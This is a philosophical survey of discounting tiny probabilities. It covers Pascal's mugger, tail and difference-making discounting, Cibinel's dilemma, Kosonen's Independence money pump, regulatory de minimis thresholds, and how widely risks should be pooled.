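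Like Kosonen, Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*, 2024) appeals to a vague threshold. Just as no particular grain of sand turns a collection into a heap, no particular reduction makes a probability negligible, so any exact boundary will look absurd. Barrett thinks the ranking is right when one probability is clearly negligible and the other clearly is not.

### Cibinel's dilemma

The publisher's case shows that a discounter needs a way to distinguish improbable outcomes it may ignore from improbable outcomes that together make up most of a gamble. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every such method either delivers fanatical verdicts, as bad as those of expected utility theory, or leads to cyclic preferences.

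Tail discounting gives fanatical verdicts because it ranks final outcomes, whatever their cause. It pools the threats with one another and with every other way things could turn out equally badly. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of suffering some terrible fate whatever it does, and a mugger threatens it with the same fate. The agent thinks the probability that he can carry out the threat is 1 in 10 quadrillion. If there were no other risk, the agent would ignore him. But the 1% risk is already far above t, so the probability the mugger adds counts in full, and the agent pays if the fate is bad enough.

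Barrett gives a similar example with benefits. A donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research that has 1 chance in 10¹⁸ of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. A donor who uses tail discounting saves the 1,000. If they then learn that there is a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever they do, they fund the research instead, even though their own chance of making a difference has not changed. Tarsney argues that nearly all practical cases are like this. For example, a voter's candidate usually has a moderate chance of winning, and one more vote raises it very slightly. In such choices, tail discounting can be no less fanatical than maximising expected value.

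An agent can avoid these verdicts by considering only the difference it makes. Barrett calls this difference-making discounting. For each option, the agent subtracts what would have happened anyway from the outcome in each state, then trims the tails of the differences. The mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion chance is then considered on its own and falls well within the tail. The publisher still withdraws her book, because all two million threats depend on her choice. When many threats target a single choice, the method seems to give the right answer with or without other risks in the background.

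Its drawback is that the agent's preferences depend on where it starts, which leads to cycles. Barrett describes three options and a threshold of 5%. "Cold" pays $1,000,000 for certain. "Medium" adds a bonus of $50 but carries a 5% chance of losing the million. "Hot" adds a bonus of $100 but carries a 10% chance of losing it. An agent that has Cold and is offered Medium ignores the 5% chance of loss and accepts for the extra $50. With Medium as the new status quo, Hot offers another $50 for another 5% chance of losing the million, so the agent accepts again. From Hot, however, going back to Cold offers a 10% chance of recovering the million. The agent ignores only half of this chance, so it would pay up to about $55,000 to return to Cold.

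Under ordinary tail discounting, the agent would have stopped at Medium. Medium is still better than Cold, but it is worth $1,000,050 and Hot only about $944,500, because the agent assesses the 10% chance of losing the million as a whole and can ignore only half of it. Since ordinary tail discounting applies to final outcomes, it includes a risk that the agent has already accepted. For the same reason, it leaves the agent vulnerable to the mugger when there is a serious background risk.

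Cibinel argues that a discounter who lets the threshold change with the context still faces one problem or the other. Barrett accepts the drawbacks of difference-making discounting, and argues that fanatics face similar ones. The method violates stochastic dominance, but it respects the principle that an agent's choice should not depend on things the agent cannot affect, such as how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Barrett uses an example from Jeffrey Russell to show that fanatics cannot fully satisfy both principles either.

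In Russell's example, a pointer lands on the left or the right with equal probability. One gamble, Leftie, creates 2 happy lives if the pointer lands on the left. If it lands on the right, someone tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and the gamble creates 4, 8, 16 or more lives depending on the number of tosses. Rightie is the same with the sides reversed. Both gambles give the same probability of creating any given number of lives, so stochastic dominance ranks them equally. Now suppose that one Leftie will happen anyway. Adding a second Leftie gives totals of 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, while adding Rightie gives 6, 10, 18, 34 and so on with the same probabilities. Stochastic dominance now favours Rightie, purely because of a background that the agent cannot change. This conflict affects anyone who sets no limit on the value of outcomes, so Barrett denies that it counts against discounters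 in particular. Barrett responds similarly to arguments from inconsistent choices over time, saying that fanatics make such choices too and that theirs are if anything more worrying.

Even if Barrett is right about fanatics, the cycle remains a serious problem for an agent under threat, because each trade looks harmless and the agent no longer counts the risk it has already accepted. Tarsney presents Cibinel's dilemma as part of a more general conflict. An agent cannot avoid fanaticism in every choice, including choices that slightly shift a moderate probability, if it also accepts that preferences do not go in a circle, that a weak form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences, in which an agent prefers neither the safe option nor the long shot and doesn't regard them as equally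 good. On that view, an agent who faces a mugger's threat alongside other serious risks might have no preference between paying and refusing.

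## Can someone profit by cutting a risk into ignorable pieces?

A threatener who wants payment doesn't profit by cutting a risk into ignorable pieces, because an agent that ignores a threat pays nothing. Suppose a blackmailer could convince a shopkeeper that the shop has a 1-in-100 chance of burning down unless the shopkeeper pays, but instead sends him 20,000 letters, each with an independent 1-in-2-million chance of leading to a fire. A shopkeeper who considers the letters one at a time, with a threshold t of 1 in a million, throws them all away, so the blackmailer would have done better with the single threat. The shopkeeper keeps his money but still has about a 1% chance of a fire.

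The shopkeeper may well come to harm, but nobody has exploited him in the more specific sense that philosophers usually give the word. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* examines arguments that try to show that certain preferences are irrational. In such an argument, a person with those preferences pays to keep something they could have kept for free, despite knowing from the start which choices were coming. Rabinowicz, in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes the exploiter as a clever bookie who knows no more than the victim and whose offers lead the victim to a guaranteed disadvantage. The shopkeeper pays nobody, and 99 times out of 100 he loses nothing.

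Splitting a risk helps people who want the agent to ignore it. If the shopkeeper hires no guard, that helps an arsonist who would rather see the shop burn than collect money. A business gains if it can get someone else to take on its risks cheaply.

### Selling a risk in slices

Suppose a shipping firm offers an agent $1 per voyage to cover the damage if the ship explodes. Each voyage has an independent 1-in-2-million chance of an explosion, which would cost $100 million. The expected cost is $50, so an ordinary insurer would charge at least that much. The agent ignores the explosion because its probability is half the threshold, so it counts only the $1 payment and accepts. The firm then makes the same offer for each later voyage.

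| Voyages covered | Agent receives | Chance of at least one explosion | Expected cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1 in 2 million | $50 |
| 3 | $3 | 1.5 in a million | $150 |
| 2,000 | $2,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 |
| 2 million | $2 million | 63% | $100 million |
| 9.2 million | $9.2 million | 99% | $460 million |

After two million voyages, the firm has paid the agent $2 million to take on an expected loss of $100 million. The agent's mistake was charging too little, not accepting a 63% chance of an explosion. An expected-utility maximiser that counted each dollar as one unit of utility might cover the same voyages, but at $51 each it would have collected $102 million.

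The agent's price also doesn't depend on how likely the ignored harm is. Barrington imagines a clinician who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 and has two doses of a vaccine. One has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. The other is a hundred times more likely to kill, but the clinician is indifferent between them. Breaking ties by ordinary expected utility would lead her to choose the safer dose, but a supplier could reverse that choice by paying her a cent. The size of the harm makes no difference either. Barrington also describes a driver who ignores the chance of hitting someone on the way to work, and who is just as willing to drive a car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hit anyone. The shipping firm could likewise load its ships with ten times the explosives and still pay $1.

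People can also buy valuable bets from the agent for almost nothing. Barrington describes a bet that costs a penny and pays $1 billion if a certain firefighter is at home, which has a probability of 1 in 365. An agent that ignores probabilities below 1 in 350 turns it down. If the agent already held a claim to $1 billion on the same condition, it would sell the claim for a penny.

Someone who wants a risk ignored may also be able to split it within a single choice by making the possible harms slightly unequal, as with the threats to the publisher. Barrington compares two military commanders who must not risk killing civilians but may ignore probabilities below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile with a 0.4% chance of going astray. A stray missile from Boris's test would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he may not test it. One from Doris's test would hit a building with either 99 or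 101 people in it, with a 0.2% chance of each, so she may test hers. A manufacturer that wanted the test to go ahead would therefore prefer two slightly different buildings in the danger zone to one. In a more extreme case from Barrington, the pieces that the agent ignores make up 99.9% of the total probability.

Tail discounting prevents the trick with the buildings, but not always the trick with the ships. If several ships are at sea together, an agent that uses tail discounting counts the risks it already carries and refuses to cover the third. But if each ship returns to port before the firm makes its next offer, the agent has no outstanding risks to count and accepts every time.

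### Isaacs's objection and a reply

In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs objected to Smith's defence of discounting small probabilities. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, summarises the objection as the charge that people who ignore small probabilities will accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Kosonen describes it as a problem about choices made over time.

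The voyages show how repetition can produce that result. Whatever the agent's threshold, suppose it is offered a small reward for taking a risk p just below that threshold. It accepts, and it accepts each later offer on the same terms. When p is tiny, the chance of escaping n such risks is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which approaches zero as n grows. The chance of disaster reaches 99% after about 4.6/p offers, which is 9.2 million for the ships. Because the agent ignores each risk, any payment is enough. At a hundredth of a cent per voyage, it would take on a 99% chance of losing at least $100 million for about $920.

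According to Kosonen, Smith and Monton replied that an agent ought to evaluate relevantly similar choices together. If the agent treats all two million voyages as one decision, the probability of an explosion is 63%, far above t, and the agent refuses the deal. Grouping three voyages is enough for the agent to refuse, because it then weighs an expected cost of $150 against a payment of $3. The firm could still get cover for two voyages at $1 each, since their combined probability of an explosion is just below t, but not for a third. The reply depends on some account of which choices belong in the group.

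An agent that knows how many voyages there will be can protect itself in nearly the same way by reasoning backwards from the last one. It will cover the last two voyages, because their combined risk is below the threshold. At the third from last, it knows that it will accept two more. Accepting now would bring the total above the threshold, so it refuses, and it refuses every earlier offer for the same reason. The firm can therefore make a large profit only from an agent that does not foresee the later offers or does not take them into account. Even then, the agent has a 37% chance of finishing two million voyages without an explosion and gaining $2 million, so the sale is a very bad bet but not a guaranteed loss.

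Kosonen notes that Smith's view lets the agent choose a threshold below every relevant probability whenever there are finitely many possible outcomes, which gives Smith another possible defence. Such an agent would take the risk of an explosion into account from the first voyage. But it would also take into account the chance that Bostrom's mugger is telling the truth, so the rule would no longer stop Pascal from handing over his wallet.

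Evaluating choices together also makes discounting more like expected-utility maximisation, the theory it was supposed to replace. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when people consider the larger series to which a decision belongs, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value every time. In the ship example, 200 million voyages would lead to about 100 explosions, give or take ten or twenty, so the cost would almost certainly be roughly $50 a voyage. A discounter who considered the whole series would therefore want about the same premium as an expected-utility maximiser. Monton and Smith can accept this for ships, since they wanted to ignore the mugger, not the shipping risks, but the threshold then has much less influence on choices that recur often.

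### The Independence Money Pump

The agent can avoid the sale of sliced risks by looking ahead. Kosonen describes a different case, adapted from Gustafsson, in which looking ahead costs the agent money. The case relies on a conflict between discounting and Independence, one of the four consistency conditions from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility theory. Independence requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with some probability p, and otherwise Z, to a lottery that gives Y with probability p, and otherwise Z. The reasoning is that Z is the same in both lotteries, so it should not affect the choice.

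Discounting violates this condition because putting an option into a lottery lowers the probabilities of its outcomes, which may push one option's prize below the threshold but not the other's. The following example uses a 1% threshold and counts each dollar as one unit of utility.

| | By itself | As the prize in a lottery with a 2% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe prize | $10,000 for certain | 2% chance of $10,000 |
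| Risky prize | 30% chance of $50,000 | 0.6% chance of $50,000 |

By itself, the risky prize is worth $15,000, so the agent prefers it to the safe one. In the lottery, the chance of $50,000 is only 0.6%, which the agent ignores, so it prefers the 2% chance of $10,000. A naive discounter values that chance at $200, and an agent that uses tail discounting values it at about $102. (An expected-utility maximiser prefers the risky prize in both cases, and values the two lotteries at $300 and $200.)

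The money pump has two stages. The agent starts with a free ticket that has a 2% chance of winning $10,000. Before the draw, an exploiter offers to leave the agent alone for $10. If the agent declines and the ticket wins, the exploiter will offer to exchange the $10,000 for a 30% chance of $50,000. The agent knows all this from the start.

Kosonen's agent reasons backwards. If the ticket won, it would prefer the risky prize and accept the exchange. Declining the first offer therefore leaves it with a 0.6% chance of $50,000, which it treats as worthless. Paying $10 to avoid the exchange leaves it with a 2% chance of $10,000, which it values at far more than $10, so it pays. But if it had declined both offers, it would have had the same ticket and been exactly $10 richer, whether or not the ticket won.

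Kosonen says that evaluating similar choices together does not help here. The agent already considers both stages at once, which makes the chance of $50,000 too small to count, so it isn't overlooking a risk that builds up from one choice to the next. The best plan for the two stages together is to decline twice, but the agent expects to abandon that plan if the ticket wins.

### Three ways out

The agent could stop looking ahead and choose myopically, picking whatever seems best at each stage. It then keeps its ticket and its $10, and exchanges the prize if it wins. Kosonen considers this policy foolish, and shows that an exploiter can take money from an agent that follows it by reversing the order. The agent now starts with a 0.6% chance of $50,000, which it considers worthless, and pays $10 to swap it for a 2% chance of $10,000. If that ticket wins, the exploiter offers a 30% chance of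 $50,000 in place of the prize, and the agent accepts. Overall it again has a 0.6% chance of $50,000, but it has spent $10 that an agent that looked ahead would have kept.

Myopic choice also undermines the purpose of discounting. Kosonen describes a series of gambles for an agent whose threshold is just below 1%. The first offers a 1% chance of $10 and otherwise costs a cent. If the agent wins, it can exchange the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $10. If it wins again, it can exchange the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million and a 99% chance of losing $10,000. The agent takes each gamble because it is attractive when offered. Together, the three gambles give it a 1-in-a-million chance of $10 million and an almost certain loss, which is the sort of long shot a discounter wants to avoid.

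Resolute choice works better at first. A resolute agent makes a plan at the beginning and follows it unless something unexpected happens. In the original money pump, it would plan to decline both offers. If the ticket won, it would keep the $10,000 even though it would then prefer the risky prize. Kosonen allows that a discounter might accept this.

The difficulty comes when the plan involves a terrible outcome instead of a prize. Suppose the agent has a 98% chance of receiving $10. Otherwise it must play a game with a 49% chance of death and a 51% chance of $10. The overall probability of death is 0.98%, just below the threshold, so the agent ignores it and values its position at $10. Now suppose that if the agent has to play the game, somebody will offer to let it leave with nothing. It would accept, because by then its risk of death would be 49%. It would then get nothing in 2% of cases,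 so the offer reduces the value of its position to $9.80. The agent would therefore pay 5 cents in advance to prevent the offer.

A resolute agent saves the 5 cents by planning to refuse the way out. If it then has to play, it accepts a 49% chance of death for $10. Kosonen writes that "no reasonable theory recommends making this choice". The example works however bad the terrible outcome is. An agent that isn't resolute does little better, because it would still commit in advance to playing the game if it could. This seems to be the most damaging part of the argument, since it doesn't require an exploiter to make any money.

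The third escape is self-regulation, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed for agents whose preferences go in a circle. A self-regulating agent avoids options that could lead, through its own later choices, to an outcome it would not choose if it could pick directly from all the outcomes. Since the money pump involves chance, Kosonen applies the policy to plans instead of outcomes. At the first stage there are three plans: keep the ticket for free, pay $10 for the same ticket, or keep it and later exchange the prize. The agent would choose the first if it could commit to it. But if it doesn't pay, it will later accept the exchange, so it can only end up with the second or third plan. Both choices therefore lead to a plan it would not pick from the three, and self-regulation gives no guidance.

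Kosonen also considers narrower policies, such as refusing to pay for any plan that the agent could have kept for free. This would save the $10 in the original money pump, but the agent can still be made to overpay. Suppose it starts with the 0.6% chance of $50,000, and can buy a ticket with a 2% chance of $10,000 for either $10 or $20. If it pays $10 and the ticket wins, the exploiter will offer the risky exchange, but if it pays $20 he will not. The agent pays $20, twice what it needed to, because it knows it would accept the exchange. The policy does not prevent this, because the agent did not have the ticket to begin with.

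The agent could go further and refuse every plan that it could have had for less. It would then buy neither ticket and keep the 0.6% chance, though by its own standards the $20 ticket is much better. Kosonen finds it arbitrary to forbid overpaying while allowing the agent to end up with something worse. An exploiter could also get around this policy by slightly changing the ticket's probability of winning, because the agent could not have had that exact plan for less.

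### How serious is the exploitation?

A discounter might reply that nobody has cheated the agent, because it was always going to exchange the $10,000 if it won, and so never had the option of keeping the original ticket for free. Kosonen answers that this misunderstands money pumps. The option was unavailable only because of the agent's preferences, and the money pump is meant to show that those preferences are irrational. An agent with different preferences could have faced the same two offers and kept its $10.

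Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that the argument makes discounting less plausible, and that much of it also applies to other theories that violate Independence. In her thesis, Kosonen observes that philosophers who reject Independence for reasons unrelated to tiny probabilities might defend themselves with resolute choice. Discounters cannot use this defense, because resolute choice leads them to the game with a 49% chance of death.

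She is less troubled by a related money pump that involves a single trade. An agent with a threshold of 1% ignores a 0.9999% chance of a large prize but not a 1% chance, so it will pay a substantial sum to swap the first for the second. The exploiter almost certainly gives up nothing in return, but the agent does get a slightly better chance of the prize, so the exploitation isn't pure.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argues that it is expected-utility maximisers who will needlessly end up, with high probability, poor and close to death, because they accept gambles like the St Petersburg game and offers like the mugger's. Kosonen concedes that a maximiser with unbounded utility will accept gambles that come arbitrarily close to a certain loss. In later work, Isaacs and Jeffrey Russell discuss versions of Independence that cover infinitely many possibilities. Kosonen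 points out that agents with unbounded utilities violate these versions and are therefore open to money pumps.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that when infinities are involved, Dutch books (sets of bets that together guarantee a loss) do not show that an agent is irrational. If they are right, a maximiser with unbounded utility can be rational even if an infinite series of trades would ruin it. Discounters cannot use this defence against the Independence Money Pump, because it needs only two offers and a few outcomes.

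The amounts at stake depend on the threshold. A threshold of 1% makes the agent easy to exploit, but if t is 1 in a million, a ticket with twice that chance of winning $10,000 is worth 2 cents, and the agent will not pay more than that to protect it. With Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, the prize would have to be about a quadrillion dollars before the agent would pay $1. A threshold this low also makes it impractical to sell risks in slices. If each slice were just below Monton's threshold and the agent accepted one every second, it would take more than 60 million years to build up a 63% chance of disaster, compared with less than three hours at Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

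## How widely must risks be taken together?

Smith and Monton reply to Isaacs that an agent ought to evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This is a form of pooling, in which the agent compares the threshold t with the joint probability of several risks instead of with each risk alone. Pooling protects the agent from the shipping firm, but it leaves open how many risks to pool. A driver deciding whether to fasten her seat belt could consider the next mile, today's trip, every trip she will ever make, or every danger she will ever face. Her chance of death is below 1 in a million for the mile and the trip, but far above that for a lifetime, so she can't apply the threshold until she decides which risks to count.

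### One chemical or hundreds

Health regulators had the same difficulty in the 1980s. They call a risk small enough to ignore a de minimis risk, after the legal phrase for matters too trivial for a court. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in a National Academies volume that draws on a 1984 paper by C. Whipple, compares ignoring such a risk to a policeman's decision not to ticket a driver for going one mile an hour over the limit. Chemists had learned to detect substances at a few parts per billion or even per trillion, and carcinogens had turned out to be common, even in natural foods. An agency that had a duty to regulate them all but lacked the resources needed a way to set the smallest risks aside.

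*Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) lists thresholds that American agencies were using. The Environmental Protection Agency did not require anyone to clean up an inactive waste site if it added less than 1 in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of a heavily exposed person. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same figure for certain carcinogenic food additives, and calculated the risk for someone at the 90th percentile of consumption. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration did not regulate a carcinogen if the risk over a working life was substantially below 1 in 1,000.

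These thresholds pool risks over a lifetime instead of a day, but they apply to one substance or one site at a time. The National Academies warned about this with the example of drinking water that contains hundreds of chemicals, each with a negligible risk. In the same chapter, they were less worried about a single pesticide that reaches people through water, air and food, because one or two of these routes usually dominate and the total is unlikely to be more than several times the largest. They found the number of different substances "far more troubling". The FDA responded with stringent limits that account for accumulation, while experts proposed higher limits for radiation because there are far fewer sources of radiation than food additives.

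Those who set such limits still had no general method, and the chapter concedes that the aggregation of risks had received too little attention. It suggests treating a de minimis risk as too low a priority to regulate, rather than as acceptable. On that view, an official who sets a chemical aside has not declared it safe and can return to it if hundreds of similar ones turn up.

### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

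Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a threshold for negligible risk fails however risks are pooled. They begin with the philosopher Martin Peterson's remark that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. But if 10²⁰ people each ran that risk, about 100 million would die. Some writers have treated risks below 1 in 10,000 as negligible. This seems plainly wrong for the present world, where a risk near that level to everybody would mean about 800,000 deaths. It is less absurd for a population of 100, which would have about a 1% chance of losing anyone. A sensible threshold must therefore depend on how many people face the risk.

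Suppose an official may ignore a risk of 10⁻ⁿ or less only if it falls on at most m people. Let n be 4 and m be 100, and suppose that 50,000 people each face an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of death. A national regulator may not ignore this risk, because it falls on more than 100 people. But if 500 local authorities each decide for 100 people, each may ignore it. About five people will then die, and the chance of at least one death is over 99%. Lundgren and Stefánsson assume that a person's certain death cannot be negligible, so the decision has to be made for the whole population.

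They then argue that nobody could apply the threshold so widely. A regulator assessing a new chemical would have to estimate the risk to everyone alive and to people in the long run, including the effects of chemicals that companies may introduce later. Human officials cannot do this, and even a perfect reasoner might fail if the future is not yet determined. Regulators who apply the threshold locally can thus ignore a sure death, but they cannot apply it globally. Letting them choose between local and global application is no better, because the same risk would then be both negligible and not negligible.

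In this example one regulator can decide for everyone. Whether people who decide for themselves must pool their risks is a separate question, but the same difficulty arises within a single agent's life. The judge who receives 20,000 threatening letters is like the national regulator when she considers all the letters she will get in her career, and like a local authority when she considers only those that came that morning.

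Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended the threshold as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They observed that the debate had mostly relied on probabilities, and they also considered approaches that define risk in terms of uncertainty. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, replied by clarifying their own argument.

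Lundgren and Stefánsson had already considered, in their original article, whether the threshold should depend on the quality of the evidence. An agent may give heads a probability of ½ because it has excellent evidence that a coin is fair, or because it knows only that the coin has either two heads or two tails. A cautious agent might want a lower threshold in the second case, or none. They answer that their dilemma arises at every level of confidence that has a threshold. This seems right, since three hundred small risks still add up when scientists know each one precisely. Better knowledge helps an agent judge whether its risks are independent, but the agent must still decide which of them to add. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) keeps the idea of a negligible risk but measures risk by something other than probability.

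### Seat belts and road crossings

The choice of pool matters just as much for familiar dangers. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the risk of death is about 1 in a million for driving 500 miles, and so about 1 in 500 million for driving one mile. If t is 1 in a million, a driver who decides mile by mile never fastens her seat belt, even on a 500-mile journey for which she would have fastened it if she had considered the whole journey at the start.

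The figure of 8 in a million for crossing a road without looking comes from a rough calculation in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. About 2,000 injuries a year among 70 million people who each cross one road a day give a risk of 0.08 in a million per crossing. The essay multiplies this by 100, a guess at how much more likely an injury is without looking. The table applies both figures to someone who drives 10,000 miles a year and crosses one road a day, assuming each day's risk is independent.

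| Period taken together | Death while driving | Injury from crossing without looking |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 18 million | 8 in a million |
| One year | 1 in 50,000 | 0.3% |
| Fifty years | 1 in 1,000 | 14% |

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash higher, at about 1 in 100. Seat belts prevent only some of these deaths, but even a tenth of the lower estimate is a hundred times the threshold.

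Pooling everything at stake in a single choice, as tail discounting does, is not enough to make the driver wear her belt, because today's risk is only 1 in 18 million. It also leaves open what counts as a single choice. A careful pedestrian might slow down, take off her headphones and look both ways. If ten such precautions contributed equally to preventing the 8-in-a-million risk, each would prevent 0.8 in a million, and an agent that considered them separately would skip all ten. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than 1 in a million flights, and the spare engine, the pilots' training and the briefing before take-off each remove only part of that danger. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* concludes that a risk deserves attention if it reaches 1 in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. This rule is cautious, but what it recommends depends on which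 ways count as reasonable.

Smith and Monton would have the driver pool choices of the same kind, but she can classify choices in many ways. A commenter on Sotala's blog post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagines an unhealthy diet that adds a 1-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Someone with a slightly higher threshold who considers the diseases one at a time will eat badly. If they instead consider the chance of getting at least one, which is about 63% if the diseases are independent, they will eat well. The driver could likewise treat commuting, shopping trips and holidays as different kinds of driving. Each distinction lets her ignore more risk, so if she dislikes wearing a seat belt, she has a motive to draw more of them.

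*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that a driver deciding whether to wear a seat belt should choose a policy for all her driving and judge it by the total risk. One reader of the essay gave a practical reason for this. If the driver talks herself out of wearing the belt today with an argument that does not depend on anything special about today, she will accept it again tomorrow. Accepting it therefore exposes her to the accumulated risk, which may be well above her threshold for ignoring risks. She should assess today's choice together with all the later choices that the same reasoning would settle in the same way.

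This answer is better than an appeal to similarity because it rests on what the driver is likely to do. But it means pooling a very large number of risks. She argues against wearing the belt on the grounds that the risk is below t, and the same argument applies equally to a threatening letter, an unlit staircase or a doubtful mushroom. An agent that accepts this argument once is likely to accept it for every risk below t that it meets in its life.

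### Ignoring what a lifetime is too short to bring

Sotala bases the threshold on a lifetime from the start, because the long-run argument for expected utility doesn't support accepting a deal that is unlikely to succeed even once in a lifetime. Suppose somebody offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and the probability that they can and will do so is 10⁻²¹. If an agent accepted one such offer every second for 60 years, it would accept about 1.9 billion offers, and the probability that none of them would succeed is still 0.999999999998.

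Sotala therefore proposes that an agent ignore a probability p if

L × p < R

where L is the number of deals with that probability that the agent could make in its life, and R is the smallest expected number of successes that it cares about. In an example with R set at 1, an agent has 1,000 units of time and three possible actions.

| Action | Time needed | Chance of success each time | Expected utility each time | Expected successes in a lifetime | Value the agent gives to always choosing it |
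|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | Unimaginably large | 3 in a trillion | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent chooses C. An ordinary maximiser would spend its whole life on B and almost certainly get nothing.

R is hard to choose. Sotala admits that setting it at 1 suggests people should not wear seat belts, because hardly anyone can expect to die in a crash even once. Sotala mentions 0.001 for a risk-averse agent, which is barely low enough for the driver in the table to fasten her belt. One commenter objected that choosing any number below 1 simply stipulates the level at which the agent stops worrying. When L × p is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one success, so R has the same function as the discounting threshold. Sotala's proposal in effect applies that threshold to a lifetime, and it gives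 no new reason for any particular value.

Another commenter described an "Inverse Lottery" that would exploit people who set R at 1. Ten thousand people take a ticket. One of them must pay $20,000, and the others each receive $1, so the organiser makes $10,001. Each ticket has an expected cost of about a dollar, but they ignore the chance of having to pay if they expect to take part fewer than 10,000 times.

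The formula also groups deals by their exact probability. One reader pointed out that a person might expect fewer than one serious car crash and fewer than one house fire in a lifetime, but more than one disaster of some sort. A sharp cut-off at 80 years would also make an agent ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years but devote its life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. Someone replied in the same discussion that nobody knows exactly how long they will live, so an agent's concern should fade gradually as the event becomes rarer. This removes the jump, but R still has to be chosen.

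### Dividing the threshold

An agent can limit its total risk without working out a joint probability every time. If it expects to face n risks, it can compare each of them with t/n instead of t. The risks it ignores are then at most n in number and each below t/n, so their probabilities add up to less than t. Since a joint probability never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities, the chance that any of the ignored harms occurs is below t, however the risks depend on one another. (Statisticians use the same device, called the Bonferroni correction, to limit false alarms when they run many tests.)

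For three threats and a t of 1 in a million, the limit for each threat is 1 in 3 million, so threats of 1 in 2 million count, as they should. With the publisher's two million threats, the limit falls to 1 in 2 trillion. The FDA's strict limits for individual additives follow the same idea, though less exactly.

Dividing the threshold partly answers Lundgren and Stefánsson. The regulator only needs to know roughly how many chemicals companies could introduce, not which ones. If it allows for 1,000 and there turn out to be 300, it has been too cautious, but it has not ignored a sure death.

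Dividing the threshold can make an agent too cautious when threats share a cause. In the earlier example, the muggers all appeal to magic, which has a probability of 1 in 1.5 million. The joint probability of harm never reaches 1 in a million, so an agent that pools the threats can ignore them all. But each threat has a probability of 1 in 2 million, so an agent that divides the threshold has to count them as soon as there are two, and it pays the muggers if they threaten something enormous. Trivial threats can also change the result by increasing n. With a thousand threats, the limit for each is 1 in a billion, even if 999 of them are about broken flowerpots. The agent could give those 999 a smaller share of t, but it would need some principle for doing so.

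A further problem arises when the agent doesn't know n, because threats arrive one after another with no obvious end. It could fix the limit at t/1,000 and hope for the best. If a million threats then arrive, each just below the limit, the agent ignores a total risk of up to 1,000t, or about 0.1%. It could instead compare the first threat with t, the second with t/2, the third with t/3, and so on. The total it might ignore is then

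t × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This comes to about 7.5t after a thousand threats and 14t after a million. It grows very slowly, but it has no upper limit.

To keep the total below t for ever, the agent needs limits with a finite sum, such as t/2, t/4, t/8 and so on. These limits shrink so fast that at the 34th threat the agent would have to take even Bostrom's mugger into account, with his probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, though it would have ignored him if he had come first. Any method that protects the agent for ever eventually has this defect, because limits with a finite sum must approach zero.

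A human agent needs protection only for a lifetime, so it can choose a generous n. If it allows for a billion risks, its limit for each is 1 in a quadrillion, which is still ten times the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gives to the mugger. The agent can then ignore him and others like him while keeping the total risk it ignores in its life below 1 in a million. But a limit this low gives much less protection against fanaticism, because a mugger to whom the agent gives a probability of 1 in a trillion can still succeed by promising enough. The limit is only twice Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, so a threshold like his, which looks absurdly small for a single decision, may be about right for an agent that has to apply it a billion times.

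### Choices as parts of a series

Debates about risk aversion provide a more general argument for pooling risks widely. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* starts with a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a less than 0.5% chance of losing money overall.

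The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows both answers. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the agent's attitude to risk. A cautious agent might weight each improvement by p², where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, a single bet is worth −100 + ¼ × 300 = −$25. Two bets are worth −$12.50, three are worth about $9, and a hundred are worth about $4,005.

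Thoma objects that people hardly ever face just one bet, since they repeatedly choose how to travel, what to eat and where to put their savings. Thoma adopts the decision theorist James Joyce's principle that choosing from a simplified description is rational only if the agent is justified in believing that it would choose the same way from a full one. For a resolute agent, the full description includes every risky choice in its life. Buchak's agent would then choose almost as an expected-utility maximiser does, since the value per bet approaches its expected value as the number of bets grows. If the theory allows narrower descriptions, its advice depends on how the agent happens to describe its situation.

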